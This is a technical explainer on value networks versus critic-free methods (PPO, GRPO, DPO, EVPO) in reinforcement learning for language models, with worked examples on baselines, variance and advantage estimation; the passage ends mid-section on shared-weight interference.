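# Separate value networks versus single-network policies in reinforcement learning and preference training

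## What do the policy, the value network and the reward model each do?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that higher-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Researchers use it to train simulated robots, game players and language models. The network that chooses the actions is called the policy, or actor. Many methods also train a second network, the value network or critic, which predicts how much reward the policy can expect from a given point onward. Other methods omit the value network, and some methods for language models also omit the scoring step. A value network for a language model can be as large as the policy, so it is worth including only if it helps enough to justify the extra memory and computation.

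### One prompt, one score

Suppose a language model is asked, "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A program scores the answer only after the model stops, giving 1 if the last line matches "2 hours 25 minutes" and 0 otherwise.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), shows that the standard vocabulary applies quite directly to language models. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given the state. A rollout, or episode, is one complete answer. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the rollout. A discount factor γ can shrink later rewards, but for language models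 it is commonly 1, meaning no discount. With no discount and a single score at the end, the return from every token is that score. Unlike in robotics, the next state is always the old state with the chosen token appended, so all the randomness in a rollout comes from the policy's sampling.

The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate the score. Ordinary neural-network training traces an error backward through the calculation to the weights, and here the trail breaks at the sampled tokens. Policy-gradient methods get around the break. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the gradient as

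$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the token it wrote, and the sum divided by $N$ is an average over the $N$ sampled tokens. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make this token more likely in this state. The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect.

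Suppose the model gets the train question right 60% of the time. Training subtracts a baseline, the expected reward, from the reward received. With a baseline of 0.6, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. Every token in a correct answer is then reinforced equally, including any false start that the model later corrected. Working out which tokens contributed to the score is called credit assignment, and a single score for the whole answer gives little information about which tokens those were.

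A value network can help locate mistakes. If the model treats clock times as decimals and writes "17.05 − 14.40 = 2.65", a good value network's prediction drops from 0.6 to perhaps 0.1 at that line, which shows where the mistake is. Generalized advantage estimation turns such predictions into an advantage for each token by blending predicted and observed rewards.

The mathematical basis for this predates language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined REINFORCE, a family of update rules in which each weight changes by a learning rate times (reward − baseline) times the gradient of the log-probability of the output. He proved that, with a common learning rate, the average update points exactly along the gradient of expected reward, provided the baseline does not depend on the output just sampled. He also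 gave a version for episodes with a single reward at the end, as in the train question. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more general result that replaces the raw reward with the expected return of each action. Their formula has no term for how a change in the policy alters which states come up, which makes it practical to estimate the gradient from samples.

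### The value network predicts, the reward model sets the goal

Developers usually train a reward model for tasks that, unlike the train question, no program can mark, such as replying tactfully to a grieving customer. The reward model is a network that learns from human or AI preferences to score a finished answer.

Newcomers regularly confuse the reward model with the value network, partly because both are usually language models whose final layer produces a number instead of a next token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the value network started out as a copy of the reward model.

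Their jobs are different, though. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, draw the line clearly. The reward model takes a prompt and a whole answer and returns one score, and its weights stay frozen while the policy trains, so that the goal holds still. The value network takes the prompt $x$ and a partial answer $y_{<t}$ and estimates what is still to come:

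$$V_\psi(x, y_{<t}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{y_{\ge t} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})}\big[r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T\big]$$

The subscript $\pi_\theta$ means that the expectation is over what the current policy would go on to write, so the correct prediction changes as the policy changes. Once training has raised the model's success on the train question from 60% to 90%, a value network that still predicts 0.6 is out of date, even though the reward for a correct answer has stayed at 1. PPO-style training therefore refits the value network after each batch of rollouts by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and return targets computed from that batch.

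| Network | What it reads | What it produces | Weights during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prompt and tokens so far | Probabilities for the next token | Change |
| Value network | Prompt and tokens so far | Reward expected from here on | Change |
| Reward model | Prompt and finished answer | A score | Fixed |
| Reference model | Prompt and tokens so far | Probabilities for the next token | Fixed |

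If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers, and even a perfect value network will predict the inflated scores. Errors in the value network don't change the training goal, but they can interfere with how the policy learns to reach it. When the value network is used only as a baseline, its errors don't change the average update. Sutton and colleagues showed that adding any function of the state leaves their theorems intact, although the choice of function can greatly affect the variance. Bootstrapping is riskier because it replaces the reward finally observed with the value network's later predictions, and errors in those predictions can also bias the average update.

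Whether a network is a value network or a reward model depends on its role, and some cases are close to the boundary. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so it produces intermediate numbers much as a value network does, but those numbers are part of what the policy is supposed to maximize. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) turned a value network into a reward model. It took a policy and a value network from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze the value network, calibrated its output, and continued training with that output as the only reward. The network then defined the goal, so any errors in it became errors in the goal.

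Training can therefore use either network without the other. Training on the train question, for example, could use a value network but no reward model, since a program does the scoring.

### The standard pipeline for human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts together. The InstructGPT project is the usual reference point, and it ran in three steps.

The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting policy, and a frozen copy of such a model later serves as the reference model.

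Next came the preferences. Labelers, from a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs, 36 of them in the case of nine answers. To turn pairs into scores, the project used what is in effect the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a labeler preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

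$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training the reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The team fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model is fitting a tendency among them and can hardly predict their choices more accurately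 than that.

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model, with a penalty for straying. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

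The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Implementations usually add the penalty to the reward at each token, as $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a token that the policy considers twice as likely as the reference model does lowers the reward by about 0.07. An answer in RLHF therefore receives small penalties or bonuses at each token as well as one large reward at the end, and the value network has to predict the sum of both.

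The algorithm that did the optimizing was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Rollouts are expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and further steps on the same data can go badly wrong. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, the token's probability now divided by its probability at the time of writing, and maximizes

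$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing for a token with a positive advantage once that token is 20% more likely than before, and for a token with a negative advantage once it is 20% less likely. Taking the minimum deliberately makes the rule asymmetric. If an update has lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage, the clip does not apply, and the objective still falls by the full amount.

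Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. The best variant that used a KL penalty instead scored 0.74. The version with neither the clip nor the penalty scored −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

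RLHF commonly uses both the clip and the reference-model penalty because they restrain different changes in the policy. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. Many small updates that the clip permits could still move the policy far from where it started, and only the reference-model penalty, which compares the policy with its frozen starting point, penalizes that drift.

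### What "single network" can mean

The phrase "single-network policy" covers three designs that have little in common beyond the count, and even the count is loose.

In one design, a single network outputs both next-token (or next-action) probabilities and a value prediction, using mostly the same weights for each. Schulman and colleagues give a combined loss for this design, which adds the squared error of the value prediction, scaled by an adjustable coefficient, to the policy objective. This is still actor-critic training because the network learns a value function as well as a policy.

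Another design trains the policy on rewards without a learned value function. REINFORCE can work this way, and so does Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to the paper, GRPO drops the value network because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. The paper's training run still used a reward model and a reference model, so it kept more than one network in memory.

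Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, a value network, or new answers sampled during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to rewrite the reward in the KL-penalized objective in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so a classification-like loss on preference pairs is enough. DPO still uses the frozen reference model.

These are different choices, and evidence about one does not transfer to the others. Experiments on shared weights test whether two losses help or interfere with each other inside one network. Comparisons of PPO with GRPO can keep the reward and the policy objective the same and vary only how the advantage is estimated, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) did across more than 1,200 training runs. A comparison of PPO with DPO changes the value network, the reward model and the source of the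 answers all at once. If DPO does better in such a test, that result alone doesn't show whether the value network hurt PPO's performance or helped it while something else in the pipeline hurt it.

### A short history

The two-part design goes back at least to *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), in which one element chose the pushes to balance a pole on a moving cart and another, the "adaptive critic", learned to turn a rare failure signal into moment-to-moment evaluations. Williams published REINFORCE, which needs no critic, in 1992, but it attracted little interest for control problems; Sutton and colleagues wrote that learning a value function "appears to be essential for rapid learning." PPO followed in 2017, usually with a value network, and InstructGPT applied it to language models at scale in 2022. DPO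 appeared in 2023 and GRPO in 2024. After DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning performance with GRPO in early 2025, Wei and colleagues recount, open-source developers largely abandoned value networks, citing their memory use, their unreliable estimates and the simplicity of training without them. In 2026 several groups brought them back. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value network learned more from the same number of samples than methods without one. Yang and colleagues still found critic-free methods dominant in the middle of the year, and by November Wei and colleagues had concluded that neither PPO nor GRPO is better across the board, and that which one performs better depends on batch size, how heavily training relies on the value network's predictions, and the complexity of the task.

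## How does a learned baseline change the noise and bias of advantage estimates?

A value network can affect both the noise and the bias of a policy update, which are the two ways the update can differ from the true gradient. Noise, or variance, arises because training computes each update from a limited number of rollouts. It would change with a fresh batch from the same policy, and more rollouts average it out, whereas bias remains however many rollouts there are. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) considered bias more harmful because noise increases the number of samples needed, while bias can lead training to a policy that is not even locally optimal.

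### Why subtracting a baseline does not bias the update

Let $b(s)$ be any baseline that does not depend on the action $a$ sampled in state $s$. Its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

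The action probabilities sum to 1 whatever the policy's weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Changing the baseline therefore changes individual updates but not their average. A value network that predicts 0.6 for the train question and one that predicts 1,000 give the same expected gradient, but the second would make training far too noisy.

Schulman and colleagues proved the result for whole rollouts, where the baseline may depend on every state and action before the current one. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give a version for language models in which the baseline may use extra information, provided it is independent of the current token given the text so far. The baseline can use a reference solution or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but not later tokens of the same answer, because the current token may have influenced them. In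 one of their experiments, the value network received the completed grid of a Sudoku puzzle that the policy was trying to solve.

Breaking the independence condition biases the gradient and can lead training to a worse policy, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026). A developer can easily break it by accident by refitting the value network to a batch before computing that batch's advantages. In the extreme case Schulman and colleagues describe, the network fits the batch so closely that every prediction error is zero, so every advantage is also zero and the policy learns nothing. They avoided this by computing advantages with the old value network and refitting it afterward. GRPO's group average also breaks the condition because it includes the reward of the answer it is scoring, but before any normalization, this only scales the update by $(K-1)/K$ for a group of $K$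 answers.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The proof covers predictions made before an action. Generalized advantage estimation can also use predictions made after it. The building block is the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which compares the prediction before an action with the reward for that action plus the discounted prediction after it. When the model in the train question writes "17.05 − 14.40" and the predicted reward drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the one-step error for that line is −0.5. The estimator adds up the errors from the current step onward, giving later ones less weight:

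$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error. At λ = 1, the predictions in the middle cancel because each appears with a plus sign in one error and a minus sign in the next, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$.

For a language model with no discount, a single reward $R$ at the end and $n$ tokens still to come after the current one, the sum can be rearranged as

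$$\hat A_t = \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l})}_{\text{later predictions}} + \underbrace{\lambda^{n}R}_{\text{actual reward}} - \underbrace{V(s_t)}_{\text{baseline}}$$

When λ = 1, the value network's predictions for later states cancel, leaving only $V(s_t)$. This is an ordinary baseline, so a bad value network makes the update noisy but cannot bias it. When λ is below 1, the later predictions remain. The next state contains the token just written, so the proof that baselines add no bias does not cover these predictions, and their errors can bias the update toward some tokens over others.

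Suppose the model begins the train question by converting the times to minutes half the time and by treating them as decimals the other half. Converting leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and decimals only 10%. The value network correctly predicts 0.5 at the start but then gets things backward, predicting 0.3 after the conversion and 0.5 after the decimals. Treat the choice of method as one action and the rest of the answer as another. The average advantages are then:

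| λ | Converting to minutes | Using decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

At λ = 0, training discourages the better method, and more rollouts would not correct this. At λ = 0.5, it favors the better method, but the gap between the two shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3. With an accurate value network, bootstrapping removes noise without adding bias. If the network predicted 0.9 and 0.1 for the two methods, λ = 0 would always give +0.4 for the better one and −0.4 for the other, while λ = 1 would give either method +0.5 or −0.5 depending on how the rest of the answer turned out. A discount γ below 1, however, biases the gradient estimate for the undiscounted reward even when the value network is perfect.

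Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate values of λ worked best on two control tasks: 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, averaged over 21 random seeds, and 0.96 to 0.99 for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to run. When the robot had to stand up from the ground, a value network helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. Setting λ = 0, which relies entirely on the value network's next prediction, produced too much bias and poor performance.

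These settings do not carry over directly to language models. With λ at 0.95, the weight on the actual reward falls to about 0.6% for a token 100 tokens from the end, so almost all of that token's training signal comes from the value network. Venkatraman and colleagues set λ much closer to 1, at 0.999888, so that the first token of an 8,192-token answer still received about 40% of the final reward. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, this clearly beat λ = 1 across two seeds. A little bias can therefore be worth accepting for language models too, but a search over only 0.95 and 1 would miss such values. Some methods now adjust λ to the length of the answer.

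### How much noise does a value network remove?

When λ = 1, a learned baseline changes only the noise in the advantage estimates. An example with three equally common prompts shows how much noise it can remove. The policy succeeds on them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage multiplies each update, so its average square is a rough measure of noise.

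Without a baseline, the multiplier is 1 for half of all answers and 0 for the rest, so its mean square is 0.5. Subtracting the overall success rate of 0.5 makes every multiplier +0.5 or −0.5, which lowers the mean square to 0.25. Subtracting each prompt's true success rate $p$ instead gives a mean square of $p(1-p)$ for that prompt. This is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for the three prompts, or 0.143 on average. The remaining noise comes from randomness in sampling the answers, so no prediction made from the prompt alone can remove it.

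A real value network makes errors. If they average zero and are unrelated to that luck, their variance adds to the 0.143. An error variance of 0.02 (a typical error of about 0.14) gives a total of 0.163. An error variance of 0.15 (a typical error of about 0.39) gives 0.293, which is worse than subtracting the same constant everywhere. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the general point that a poor baseline might not reduce variance at all.

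Developers cannot see the true success rates during training, but they can compute explained variance from the observed returns $G$ and the predictions $\hat V$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

In this example the variance of the returns is 0.25, so the better network has an explained variance of $1 - 0.163/0.25$, or about 0.35, and the worse one about −0.17.

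| Baseline | Mean squared multiplier | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0 |
| Overall mean | 0.250 | 0 |
| Value network, error variance 0.15 | 0.293 | −0.17 |
| Value network, error variance 0.02 | 0.163 | 0.35 |
| True success rates | 0.143 | 0.43 |

Even perfect predictions explain only 43% of the variance here, so an explained variance of 0.35 is good. Explained variance is the same in the top two rows, where the baseline is 0 and 0.5, because adding a constant to every prediction does not change the variance of the prediction errors. A network that overrates every prompt by the same amount can therefore have a high explained variance and still make updates noisy.

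### EVPO: switching the value network on and off

Pan, Liu and colleagues turned this diagnostic into a training rule in *EVPO* (April 2026). They first looked at how a bad value network affects training. When they trained a language model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, explained variance stayed near or below zero for roughly the first 150 steps. During that time, the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable.

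That pattern could have had another cause, so they also deliberately degraded a working value network's predictions. They trained a model on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a slippery grid with holes, until performance leveled off. They then continued training for 150 steps while adding random noise to every value prediction, with standard deviations of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The predictions averaged about 0.5 in magnitude. Performance fell further with each increase in noise, and training collapsed at 10.

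The test is good evidence that a noisy value network harms the policy, but it does not show that the harm begins when explained variance falls below zero. Rewards were 0 or 1 apart from a small formatting penalty, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 must push explained variance well below zero. With a standard deviation of 10, at which training collapsed, explained variance would be below −100.

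Pan and colleagues tested the opposite intervention in two further experiments. In one, they replaced the value network's predictions with the batch average for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake. In the other, they trained the value network alone for 200 steps before updating the policy. Both changes made learning faster and steadier.

Their theorem explains why zero is a natural dividing line. An observed return is the true value of the state plus luck, and a prediction is the true value plus the network's error. If error and luck are independent, then

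$$\text{EV} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{value}} - \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{value}} + \sigma^2_{\text{luck}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$ is how much the true values differ between states. A constant baseline misses all of those differences, so its error is $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$. The denominator is positive, so explained variance is above zero exactly when the network's errors are smaller than the constant's. In the three-prompt example $\sigma^2_{\text{value}}$ is 0.107, which lies between the two networks' error variances of 0.02 and 0.15.

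The paper presents this as a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining two uncertain estimates by their reliability. The ideal baseline mixes the network's prediction with the batch average, with weight $K = \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{error}}+\sigma^2_{\text{value}})$ on the average. PPO corresponds to $K=0$ and GRPO to $K=1$. Computing $K$ requires knowing the true values, but the sign of explained variance shows whether $K$ is above or below one half. EVPO therefore uses the value network when explained variance in the current batch is positive and the batch average otherwise. It trains the value network in both cases, so it saves no memory compared with PPO.

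Pan and colleagues compared EVPO with four other training methods, including StarPO-S and DAPO, on Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop (finding and buying a product that matches a description) and competition mathematics. StarPO-S is a form of PPO that discards the rollouts whose rewards vary least. DAPO is a form of GRPO that, among other changes, resamples when all the answers in a group get the same reward. The mathematics runs used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the other runs used a 3-billion-parameter model.

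| Method | Uses a value network | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| StarPO-S | Yes | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | No | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | No | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | When EV is positive | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

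EVPO scored highest on all four tasks. PPO beat GRPO on three and was slightly behind on the fourth. These are the best validation scores reached during training, on 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the table doesn't show the spread across training runs. EVPO's lead over DAPO in mathematics is 3.1 percentage points, or about one problem in 32. The lead on Sokoban is much less likely to be due to luck in the test set.

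The switch mostly behaved as the theory predicts. On Sokoban, WebShop and mathematics, EVPO used the batch average often at first and less as the value network improved. On FrozenLake the trend reversed around step 80, when training stalled. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. Lower thresholds let an undertrained value network slow early training, while higher ones led to a collapse later, when the policy needed more detailed feedback than the average could give.

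### Is GRPO's baseline really a constant?

The theorem compares the value network with a baseline that is the same in every state. GRPO's group average is the same for every token of an answer but differs from prompt to prompt, so whether the comparison is fair to GRPO depends on which rollouts the calculation includes.

The comparison is unfair if the batch mixes prompts. In the three-prompt example, the constant baseline has a mean squared multiplier of 0.25. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer with the average of the other seven. That average estimates the prompt's success rate with an error variance of $p(1-p)/7$, and the mean squared multiplier falls to 0.164. This is practically the same as with the value network whose error variance is 0.02, but the group average doesn't require a second network. A network with error variance 0.05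 would have an explained variance of 0.23 and a mean squared multiplier of 0.193. Under EVPO's rule, training would use that network because its explained variance is positive, even though the group average is less noisy. The network would need an explained variance of about 0.35 to match the average from a group of eight in this example.

If all the rollouts answer the same prompt, the group average is a constant, and the theorem makes the right comparison. Explained variance then measures whether the network can tell from a partial answer how likely that answer is to succeed. At the first token, the network has seen only the prompt and makes the same prediction for every rollout, so explained variance is exactly zero however good or bad that prediction is. Pan and colleagues define the rule separately for each prompt. For the Sokoban run that motivated it, though, they describe computing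 explained variance over 128 rollouts (16 × 8), which appears to pool several puzzles. The early negative values in that run therefore show that the network was worse than a single average for the whole batch, and GRPO's separate averages would have been even harder to beat.

Working prompt by prompt creates a different problem, because a handful of rewards gives only a rough estimate of variance. The guarantee that EVPO is never noisier than the better of PPO and GRPO assumes exact variances, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for small samples. EVPO also uses each batch's rewards to choose that batch's baseline, so the baseline is no longer strictly independent of the actions it helps to score.

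Venkatraman and colleagues designed an alternative, TETHER, that avoids several of these problems. It mixes the value network's prediction with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, in proportions set by how well the mixture predicted rewards in earlier batches. It measures squared error instead of explained variance, so a network whose predictions are all too high gets less weight. In tests on models with 4 billion parameters, TETHER beat a plain value network on all four tasks. It beat the group average alone on two, tied on one and lost on Sudoku. These results suggest that adding a value network to a group average helps on some tasks but not all. TETHER's runs also used more hardware than those with the group average alone.

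### Why the least noisy baseline is not always the best

So far the measure of noise has been the size of the multiplier. The actual update is the multiplier times a gradient, and some actions have much larger gradients than others. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this implies. The baseline with the lowest variance is a weighted average of returns, in which each action's weight includes the squared size of its gradient:

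$$b^*(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\,G\mid s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\mid s\big]}$$

Any other baseline adds variance equal to its squared distance from $b^*$, weighted the same way, so the average reward, or even the true value of the state, can be a poor baseline.

For example, a policy with one adjustable weight might choose between a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, picking the right one 90% of the time. The true value is then 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is nine times as large for the wrong answer as for the right one, and the baseline that minimizes variance is 0.1. With that baseline, every sample produces the same update, 0.09, so the variance is zero. With the true value as the baseline, the update is 0.01 for the right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one. Its variance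 is 0.058, compared with 0.0009 with no baseline.

Recent work, including *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), has applied the same rule to language models. That paper weights rewards by squared gradient size. Most methods still aim for accurate value predictions, which are easier to train. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) partly justifies this by proving that the baseline's mean squared error sets an upper bound on gradient variance. Better predictions lower that bound, but in the example above, even perfect predictions give noisier gradient estimates than no baseline.

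Low variance does not guarantee good learning. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested two baselines with identical variance, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one an equal distance below it. The policy chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and initially it rarely chose the best. With the lower baseline, some runs settled permanently on the 0.7 action. With the higher one, all 15 runs found the best action, though sometimes slowly. Some runs also got stuck with the minimum-variance baseline, but none did when the baseline was the true value.

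A low baseline creates a feedback loop. Almost any reward exceeds the baseline, so training reinforces whatever action the policy happened to try, and the policy then tries that action more often. With a higher baseline, a mediocre action's reward falls below the baseline, so training makes that action less likely and the policy keeps exploring. Chung and colleagues proved that in one problem, training with the minimum-variance baseline can fail, while training with a noisier one succeeds with probability 1.

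*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) analyzes natural policy gradient, a variant that makes especially large changes when it samples an unlikely action. Mei and colleagues proved that this variant is guaranteed to converge eventually to the best policy with a true-value baseline, but can fail without one. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so reduced variance cannot explain the difference. They concluded that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive.

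Ordinary policy gradients are safer, but the choice of baseline still matters when training time is limited. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that trains in several environments at once. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one, and the policy initially chooses evenly among them. With the shared average of 0.55 as the baseline, training reinforces even the worst action in the easy environment and discourages even the best action in the hard one. Liu and colleagues proved that the policy still reaches the best action eventually, as it would with a separate baseline for each environment, but many updates along the way point in the wrong direction.

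When rewards are 0 or 1, any baseline between them gives successes a positive advantage and failures a negative one. This doesn't hold for scores from a reward model, where a single average across easy and hard prompts could reinforce poor answers to the easy ones. A per-prompt average or an accurate value network avoids this. In control tasks, Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the environment's identity to the value network but not the policy. Across 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark, the better of their two designs raised the average normalized score on unseen levels by 40.8%.

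## Should the policy and the value function share one network?

If the policy and the value function are separate networks, a bad value prediction can harm the policy only through the advantages. If they share weights, training the value function also changes the policy directly. This can help, because what a network learns while predicting rewards may be useful for choosing actions, but it can also undo what the policy has learned. In experiments on games and simulated robots, it has usually worked better to keep the value loss from changing the policy's weights, at least for most of training. OpenAI separated the two networks for language models in 2020 for a similar reason, but several systems from 2026 share most of the weights again to save memory.

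### Four ways to arrange the weights

Most of a network's weights are in its body, the stack of layers that turns an input, such as a screen image or a partial answer, into a list of numbers called features. A small output layer then turns the features into action probabilities or a predicted reward. The designs differ in which weights the value loss can change.

| Design | What the value loss changes | Main drawback |
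|---|---|---|
| Two full networks | The value network only | A second body to store and train |
| Shared body, two outputs | The value output and the shared body | The two losses can interfere |
| Shared body, blocked value gradient | The value output only | The value output has to use features learned for the policy |
| Alternating phases | The value network throughout, the policy's body only in separate phases | Extra training phases and settings |

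To block the gradient, the software computes the features as usual but treats them as constants when it computes the gradient of the value error. The value output then learns from features trained only by the policy loss.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, introduced the alternating design, PPG for short. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate value network. After 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network to predict value too, through an extra output that has no other use. The loss in this phase is

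$$L^{\text{joint}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\tfrac12\big(V_\pi(s_t)-V^{\text{targ}}_t\big)^2 + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,D_t\Big]$$

Here $V_\pi(s_t)$ is the extra output's prediction, $V^{\text{targ}}_t$ is its target, $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities before the phase and now, and $\beta_{\text{clone}}$ sets the weight of that divergence. The first term trains the policy's body to produce features that help predict reward. The second penalizes any change in the action probabilities, so the body can learn new features while the policy keeps acting as before.

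### How the two losses interfere

With a shared body and two outputs, training minimizes the policy loss plus $c$ times the value loss. If $g_\pi$ and $g_V$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared weights, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the policy loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_\pi\rVert^2 + c\; g_\pi\cdot g_V\right)$$

The first term is the improvement from the policy loss alone, and the second is the side effect of the value loss. Suppose there are two shared weights, with $g_\pi=(1,0)$ and $g_V=(-3,4)$. At $c=0.1$ the bracket equals 0.7, so the policy improves 30% more slowly than it would with the policy loss alone. At $c=0.5$ the bracket equals −0.5, and the step makes the policy worse.

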